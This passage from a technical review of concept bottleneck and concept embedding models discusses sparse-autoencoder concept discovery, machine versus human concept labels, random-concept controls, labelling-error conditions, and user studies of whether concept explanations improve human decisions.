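Developers can also start from patterns that a trained network already uses. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. In the version that Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use, it computes its units $s$ from the network's activations $a$ and reconstructs the activations as $\hat a$:

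$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = sD,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each row of $D$ is one unit's direction among the activations. Discover-then-name CBMs run this on CLIP and use CLIP again to name the units. De Santis and colleagues extract units from an ordinary classifier, and a multimodal language model names them and labels a selected subset of images. They report better concept predictions than earlier CBMs, and higher accuracy when the models use equally few concepts per decision.

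With an autoencoder, the developer can't choose the concept vocabulary in advance, and a unit may respond to several unrelated things, so no short name fits it. The autoencoder is also trained without using the task, so many units may be irrelevant to the task label.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues use discovered units to find gaps in a human concept list. They look for a discovered unit that is aligned with two known concepts that oppose each other. Their example is a traveller who believes that moving towards one pole always means moving away from the other. Diving below the surface brings both poles closer, which reveals a missing concept, depth. In 50 simulations, their measure distinguished a round world, where depth has this effect, from a flat one, but only when they weighted each direction by its influence on the label.

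### Do machine labels match human labels?

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with existing human labels on the image collections CelebA, CUB and Shapes3D. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. All the labellers received the same human-written concept list, so phrases like "a loud, harsh cry" can't explain disagreements. The table gives precision, which falls with false detections, and recall, which falls with missed ones. Perfect agreement would give 1 for both.

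| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

LLaVA is a language model that answers questions about images. CLIP's scores are inflated because Debole and colleagues used human labels to set its threshold for each concept. The poor results on Shapes3D probably come from the images' artificial look rather than unfamiliar concepts, since these models must have seen plenty of red objects and cubes in training.

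Grounding DINO's success on CUB shows that machine labels can match human ones closely. However, CUB's labels are species-level, so a labeller that marked only what is visible in each photograph would disagree with them whenever a body part is hidden. LLaVA's prompt template also had a slot for the image's class. If that slot contained the species name, LLaVA's answers could have been based partly on general information about the species.

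Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on these labels to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, predict gender in CelebA and name the species in CUB. The first number in each cell is the F1 score for the final label, and the second measures how well the model's concept values match the human labels.

| Model (source of concept labels) | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
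| Plain CBM (people) | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Plain CBM (LLaVA) | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free CBM predicts the final label nearly as well as the model trained on human concept labels in Shapes3D and CUB, and better in CelebA, although its concepts are far worse on all three datasets. On CUB, every model except LaBo started from an image network already trained to recognise the 200 species, which helps to explain why the label-free CBM could still predict the species despite its poor concepts.

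The concept scores are best read as a ranking. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, for which random guessing gives 0.5. Taken literally, a score of 0.25 would mean that a model usually ranks images without a concept above images with it.

Machine labels increased leakage on CelebA but not on CUB. On a new leakage measure that runs from 0 to 1, the LLaVA-labelled model scored 0.99 on CelebA and the human-labelled model scored 0.41. On CUB, they scored 0.02 and 0.10 respectively. Models that predict the label badly tend to score lower, but these two were almost equally accurate on CUB.

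*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also found that CLIP wrongly labels concepts as present or absent in settings that many of these models use. Better labellers may reduce the problem, since CLIP dates from 2021 and Debole and colleagues left out larger vision-language models, which would cost more to run. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports accurate concept predictions after fine-tuning such a model to describe the concepts in words.

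### Meaningless concepts as a control

If a model is just as accurate with meaningless concepts, its accuracy is not evidence that the real concepts match their names. Tapli and colleagues tested this by using random strings and terms from Roman law as concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned concept directions with random weights.

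A small example shows why random concepts can work. Suppose a network describes a photograph with two activations, and the best score for a class is $5a_1 - a_2$. Two concepts with arbitrary weights compute

$$c_1 = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad c_2 = a_1 - a_2.$$

A linear label predictor can then use $(4c_1 + 7c_2)/3$, which equals $5a_1 - a_2$ for every photograph. This recovers the information in the activations, whatever the two concepts are called. A real network has hundreds of activations, but they often vary along far fewer directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that when the activations lie in a flat $m$-dimensional space, as few as $m$ random concepts can be enough to reproduce the original classifier exactly.

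In an experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with meaningful concept lists did only marginally better than those with random lists of the same size.

The control with irrelevant concepts becomes informative when the model can't easily undo the concept layer. After Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concepts, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

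They also propose testing the concept list before training. An image-text model scores every concept for each image, and the test converts the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1. It then computes the entropy of these shares, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches a maximum of 4.61 if all 100 score equally. On the ImageNet task, the entropy was 3.66 for concepts from GPT-3, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

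For CUB, the human attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, a much smaller difference. The attributes identify the species, so they can't be almost as irrelevant as Roman law. The image-text model may be bad at recognising them. Each bird also has many attributes, which raises the entropy even if every score is right. A poor result can therefore come from the labeller or the structure of the list rather than from irrelevant concepts.

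### Random and systematic errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied which labelling errors do harm, using artificial pictures of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. They tested each set of learned concepts with two label predictors, one that learned from the model's own concept values and one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The table gives percentages.

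| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Class correct, learned predictor | Class correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned predictor is almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts are wrong. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule does barely better than guessing, although 85% of the concept values are correct. Grounding DINO often failed to detect these concepts. Since most concepts are absent from any one picture, an encoder can miss those that are present and still get most values right.

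Concepts learned from borrowed labels can be less accurate on a new task. Those in the second row were 98% accurate on the abstract patterns they came from but only 77% accurate on the task's own pictures. Developers can estimate this risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two image collections apart. The easier the collections are to separate, the worse the concepts transfer. In these experiments, the correlation between separability and concept error was above 0.9.

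In the third row, the model is more accurate than its training labels. If a program flips each label with probability 0.25, a present concept is still labelled "present" 75% of the time, and an absent one is labelled "present" 25% of the time. An encoder that learns these rates always predicts above 0.5 for present concepts and below 0.5 for absent ones, though its probabilities are closer to 0.5 than they should be. If a labeller instead marks "boat" in every picture of water, the encoder learns that mistake, and more training data labelled the same way reinforces it.

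Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference as a condition on the errors. If $\tilde c(x)$ is the machine label, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $a(x)$ the network's activations, training on machine labels gives the intended concept when

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, a(x)\big] = 0,$$

which holds if the labels are right or if the errors are unrelated to anything the network detects. Random changes meet the condition only roughly, because a present concept can only be mislabelled as absent, and this is why they distort the probabilities.

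The errors of all three machine labellers were correlated with the activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and therefore best, average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its concepts did worst under the true rule. The correlation therefore helps to show that errors are systematic, but it is a poor way to choose a labeller by itself.

### Concept embedding models and machine-made labels

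A CEM needs concept labels as much as a plain CBM does, but it tolerates missing concepts. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore pay people to label a quarter of the concepts carefully instead of using machine labels for all of them. The user then gets a shorter explanation with more reliable terms.

Researchers have also trained CEMs on machine-made labels. For CIFAR-10, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues labelled a concept as present when its CLIP score for an image was above the median, so every concept is marked present in half the images. A concept such as "wings" fits only the birds and aeroplanes, which make up a fifth of the images, so at least 60% of its "present" labels would be wrong.

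*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes CEMs trained on CLIP's labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last two columns give average task accuracy over a full sequence of corrections, for an ordinary CEM and a version in which correcting one concept also updates the others. All figures are percentages.

| Data (source of labels) | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | CEM, during corrections | Linked concepts, during corrections |
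|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (people) | 95.4 | 69.6 | 87.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | 84.9 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (CLIP) | 83.9 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 53.3 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, concept accuracy means agreement with CLIP, and each simulated correction inserts CLIP's label. If the encoder has learned "boat" from labels that actually track the presence of water, RandInt has trained the label predictor to treat "no boat" as "no water". Someone who sees a lake without a boat would mark "boat" as absent and push the prediction in the wrong direction. The simulation can't detect this mistake because the training labels and the corrections share it.

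A CEM's task accuracy is also unlikely to expose bad labels. Suppose every concept label were a coin flip. The best probability for each concept would then be 0.5, and the mixed vector would be

$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = \tfrac12\big(\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+ + \hat{\mathbf c}_i^-\big).$$

Both vectors still depend on the photograph, so the label predictor could work as well as in an ordinary network. Training could even cancel the effect of RandInt's random corrections by making the two vectors equal. The non-linear step that Tapli and colleagues added would not prevent this, because the vectors can hold information about the label whatever the concepts are called.

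The concept labels therefore need to be checked separately. For each concept, human labels on 400 randomly chosen images are enough to estimate the accuracy of the machine labels to within about five percentage points. Rare concepts also need a separate sample of images that the machine has marked as "present". For the 143 concepts used with CIFAR-10, the basic check takes 57,200 human labels, compared with 8.6 million to label the whole collection by hand.

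Human labels can also improve machine-made ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of expert-labelled images and use a Gaussian process to spread those labels to images with similar representations in an image-text model. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each new label is, which helps to choose the images that experts should label next. With as little as 1% of the data labelled by people, the concepts were more accurate than those of models that relied on machine labels alone.

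## Do concept explanations help people decide better?

Accurate concept labels matter to a birdwatcher or a doctor only if the resulting explanations improve their decisions. Researchers have tested whether people like explanations, can use them to predict the model's output, and make better decisions with them. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A person may like an explanation that persuades them to accept a wrong diagnosis, or predict a model's output correctly without noticing that the output is wrong.

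Liking is the weakest evidence of the three. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people preferred concept explanations to heatmaps and example images because they resemble human reasoning. But people's ratings of explanations can mean little. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played Blackjack with an AI adviser and then rated its explanations. Players who had seen the adviser's concepts gave an average rating of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.74 from players who had received no explanation.

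### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether 125 crowdworkers could predict a model's output. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups ticked which concepts were present in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Their explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, like a linear label predictor, and the interface used the ticks to compute a score for each of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw example images of each scene instead.

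| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the model's actual output the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts led to the model's output, so the shortfall from 100% comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. Example images worked nearly as well and took less time. Results varied widely between participants in every group.

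When participants could choose between simpler explanations and ones that matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is supported more by participants' preferences and effort than by prediction accuracy, which was about the same with 8 and 32 concepts. It is far below the 112 concepts usually used on CUB.

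### Decisions with six concepts

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts for this reason. In two studies, they measured whether people made better decisions with a CBM. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". To avoid labels for hidden body parts, the researchers chose photographs that showed all the relevant parts.

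Participants worked under one of four conditions:

- They received no support.
- They saw only the model's label.
- They saw the label and six boxes, coloured blue for detected concepts and grey for the rest.
- They saw the same display and could click a box to change a concept and update the label.

The model represented each concept by a single number. Each participant classified ten items. The model was right on eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

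| Support | Emails correct | Sparrows correct | Sparrows correct when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy significantly, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people. But neither group did significantly better than the one that saw only the label, so the evidence that concepts help more than the label alone is weaker than the averages suggest.

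The two studies also differ in where the benefit arose. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. Participants without support did about as well as those who saw concepts, so the concepts seem to have offset the harm from the wrong label. This result comes from only six emails and was barely significant.

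On sparrows, concepts did not have this protective effect. The averages imply that, when the model was wrong, unaided people were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 55% for people who saw its label, with or without fixed concepts, and 60% for people who could edit the concepts. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that the concepts raised accuracy by making people more likely to follow correct predictions rather than by helping them spot wrong ones.

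Even a small gain over the model alone would be unusual. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, the groups that saw concepts scored two or three percentage points above the model's 80%, but the researchers had fixed the model's accuracy by choosing the items and did not test whether the margin could be due to chance.

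### Does editing the concepts help?

Being able to edit the concepts made no measurable difference to people's scores. People randomly assigned to a group that could change the concepts scored 83% on both emails and sparrows. Those who could only see the concepts scored 83% on emails and 82% on sparrows.

Among participants who could edit the concepts, 31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study never did. Excluding those 30 raises average accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%. On birds that the model misclassified, it raises accuracy from 60% to 65%.

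The comparison may be misleading because participants chose whether to edit, and those who did may already have been more careful or more interested. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since leaving out the non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. This answer is only partly convincing, because extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. The averages also imply that the non-editors scored about 77% on sparrows, while the group with fixed concepts, which saw the same boxes, scored 82%. The non-editors may therefore have been less careful or less able than the average participant, though with only 30 people, this difference could also be chance.

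Comparing each participant's own answers avoids part of the problem. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. The difference remained when the researchers included only people who had edited at some point. But participants also chose when to edit, and they may have done so for photographs in which they could see the markings clearly. On emails, editing made no significant difference.

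Results look much better when corrections are simulated, because the program always supplies the true value. Real participants changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts on sparrows and 22% on emails. They also changed 5% and 9% of the correctly detected concepts, respectively.

### When do concepts help?

From the differences between the two studies, Bogani and colleagues infer three conditions under which a CBM is more likely to improve decisions:

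1. People are unsure of the right answer and so have a reason to consider the model's explanation.
2. The concepts are objective and easy to recognise. Two of the researchers independently agreed on 90% of the concept labels for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails.
3. People actively use the option to change concepts.

The experiments can't separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The two models also differed in how much correcting their concepts could improve accuracy. Given the true concepts, the sparrow model's label predictor identified all 59 test photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% for the full model. This was expected, since the researchers had picked concepts whose labels differ between the two species. The email model was 92.3% accurate with its own concept values and about 93% accurate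 with the true ones. Correcting an email's concepts could therefore hardly improve the model's accuracy, however familiar the task or clear the concepts. This may explain much of the difference in how useful editing was.

The sparrow results are somewhat uncertain because exclusions were uneven across groups. The researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed, 130 were in the group without support and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. The researchers suggest that unaided participants were less used to reading text on the screen and so overlooked the checks. If the unaided participants who remained were more careful than those in the other groups, the study may understate the benefit of AI. After the first 400 people, the researchers stopped assigning participants fully at random so that they could fill the smaller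 groups, but an analysis of those 400 gave the same results.

Concepts did not raise people's trust in the model, as overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups with AI support. However, people who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system outperforms "a novice human user", with medians on a seven-point scale of 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for sparrows. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad when the model is wrong on one item in five. On sparrows, participants with editable concepts were more confident in their answers than unaided participants.

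Distrust can also lead people to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow results, Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs the model had classified correctly. When people could see concepts but not change them, each wrongly detected concept lowered their odds of giving the right answer by 28%. When they could edit the concepts, errors had almost no effect. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Someone who sees "striped chest" marked as absent on a plainly striped bird may reject the species label too, unless they can correct the concept and see that the label stays the same.

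### Blackjack players and dermatologists

Furby and colleagues ran two smaller studies, both with CBMs. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with an AI adviser that recognised the cards and recommended a move. The concepts included the sum of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One version of the adviser was right 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. Each version was tested with four groups of 13 players, and each of the four groups saw a different display. The table shows how often the players chose the best move. Where players could change concepts with sliders, the first figure is for those who didn't use the sliders and the second is for those who did.

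| Adviser | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts with sliders | Sliders and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% | 86.6% / 83.8% | 83.4% / 83.4% |
| 81.3% accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% | 75.7% / 84.3% | 83.5% / 86.6% |

In a single game without the adviser, players chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Showing concepts improved players' choices compared with showing the label alone, though the effect only just reached significance in a one-sided test. Using the sliders brought no significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who had them used them. With the less accurate adviser, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, but again the players had chosen whether to use them.

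In the second study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology classified ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven of them. All could edit the model's concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven participants did, making 93 changes, but only 14 of these changed the model's label. Participants agreed with the model's first prediction on 82% of the images where they edited nothing and on 66% of those where they edited something. Furby and colleagues see the 82% as a sign of excessive trust, since the model was 70% accurate, and suggest that editing helps doctors judge when to trust it. The difference could also arise because doctors edit concepts when they already disagree with the model.

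These are rare results on corrections made by people instead of a program. In most cases, the edits made the concept values more accurate but did not improve the model's labels. Only the less accurate Blackjack adviser clearly benefited. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently than people would. The sliders may also have contributed. About half of the doctors' changes were not simple corrections, and some were probably experiments to see how the label would change. Bogani and colleagues object that a slider is confusing for a concept that is either present or absent, and they used on-off boxes in their own studies.

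The dermatology study had no group without AI and none that saw only the label, so it can't show whether concepts helped the doctors. It did compare editable concepts with and without saliency maps. The six doctors who saw maps were right on 81.7% of the images, compared with 75.0% for the six who didn't, but with so few people this difference was not significant. The doctors with maps also made 11 edits, compared with 82 for those without. Because no group received maps without concepts, neither study shows which kind of explanation is better.

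### Studies of feature attribution

Attribution methods have been tested in more user studies, also with mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How well a method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios. They concluded that refining attribution further would not be enough and that users also need other kinds of information.

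One clearly positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Factory workers inspecting products and radiologists reading chest x-rays performed better with a prediction and a heatmap than with the prediction alone. In another experiment, heatmaps made non-experts more precise at finding defective products without slowing them down. Participants took about 4.5 seconds per image with a heatmap and 4.6 seconds without one.

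By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations help people decide when to rely on AI. People did no better with explanations that highlighted important input features, showed similar examples, or did both than with advice alone. The paper notes that earlier studies found the same.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study of chest x-ray analysis, participants received saliency maps, written explanations or both from a system whose predictions and explanations were sometimes wrong. Written explanations alone led people to rely on the AI too much, while combining them with saliency maps was the most useful. Written explanations name medical findings, as concept explanations do. But unlike the concept values in a CBM, they aren't necessarily used to calculate the diagnosis, and users can't edit them to see whether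 it changes. The study is therefore better evidence for combining text with maps than for or against CBMs.

Heatmaps and concepts have each improved decisions in some studies, but those studies differ too much in their tasks, models and participants to show which helps more. A fair comparison would give one group heatmaps and another group concepts for the same predictions.

### Would a concept embedding model change the result?

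No published study appears to have tested whether people make better decisions with a CEM. Furby and colleagues expect their findings to apply to CEMs, because CEMs also compute concepts first and then the label. They did not test this, and their argument does not address the CEM's vectors.

The closest experiment is by Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two bird photographs each, covering all 28 groups of CUB concepts, and to rate how likely each option was. A person could give "brown" 70% and "buff" 30%. The researchers later entered these answers into trained CEMs as corrections. The participants never saw a model's prediction and did not have to name a species.

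The CEMs handled people's answers poorly. Some corrections fixed a wrong label, but others made a right label wrong. Training on uncertain concept labels reduced the problem but did not remove it. Part of the problem was that people tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually misclassified, so the test was harder than ordinary use.

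*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* includes a study of what people can recognise in a CEM's vectors. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find sub-concepts in the vectors, such as "contains onions" within "contains vegetables", and an image-text model to name them. Twenty participants then judged sub-concepts from a CEM trained on ImageNet. They accepted 67.9% of the names as examples of the parent concept or as equivalent to it, compared with 4.0% for random words. They also agreed that 54.8% of the images labelled with a sub-concept showed it, compared with 0.9% of random images. People can therefore recognise some of the extra information in the vectors. The researchers leave open whether showing more detailed concepts would help users or overload them. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) presents two CEM variants for text, one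 of which usually gives shorter explanations, but leaves a user study to future work.

The vectors could make a CEM harder for people to learn. Bogani and colleagues told participants that the same set of blue and grey boxes could lead to different labels, because the label also depends on how strongly the model detects each concept. Displaying the exact values would remove this ambiguity in a plain CBM but not in a CEM, where the vectors also differ between photographs. What a user learns by clicking "striped chest" on one bird may therefore not hold for the next.

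A CEM might suit real users better in other respects. Participants left most wrong concepts uncorrected and changed some that were already right, and a CEM usually does better than a plain CBM both without corrections and after a few wrong ones. But this tolerance of wrong corrections could mislead people. If someone corrects a concept and the label stays the same, they may take this as confirmation, even though the label depends on information they can't see.

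An experiment could separate these effects by showing two groups the same concepts and equally accurate predictions, with one group's predictions coming from a CBM and the other's from a CEM. The task would need an incomplete set of concepts. The two sparrow species would be a poor choice because six true concepts already distinguish them, so the vectors would have little to add. Bogani and colleagues calculated that detecting a small effect in their four-group design took about 85 participants per group, compared with the 13 in each Blackjack group.
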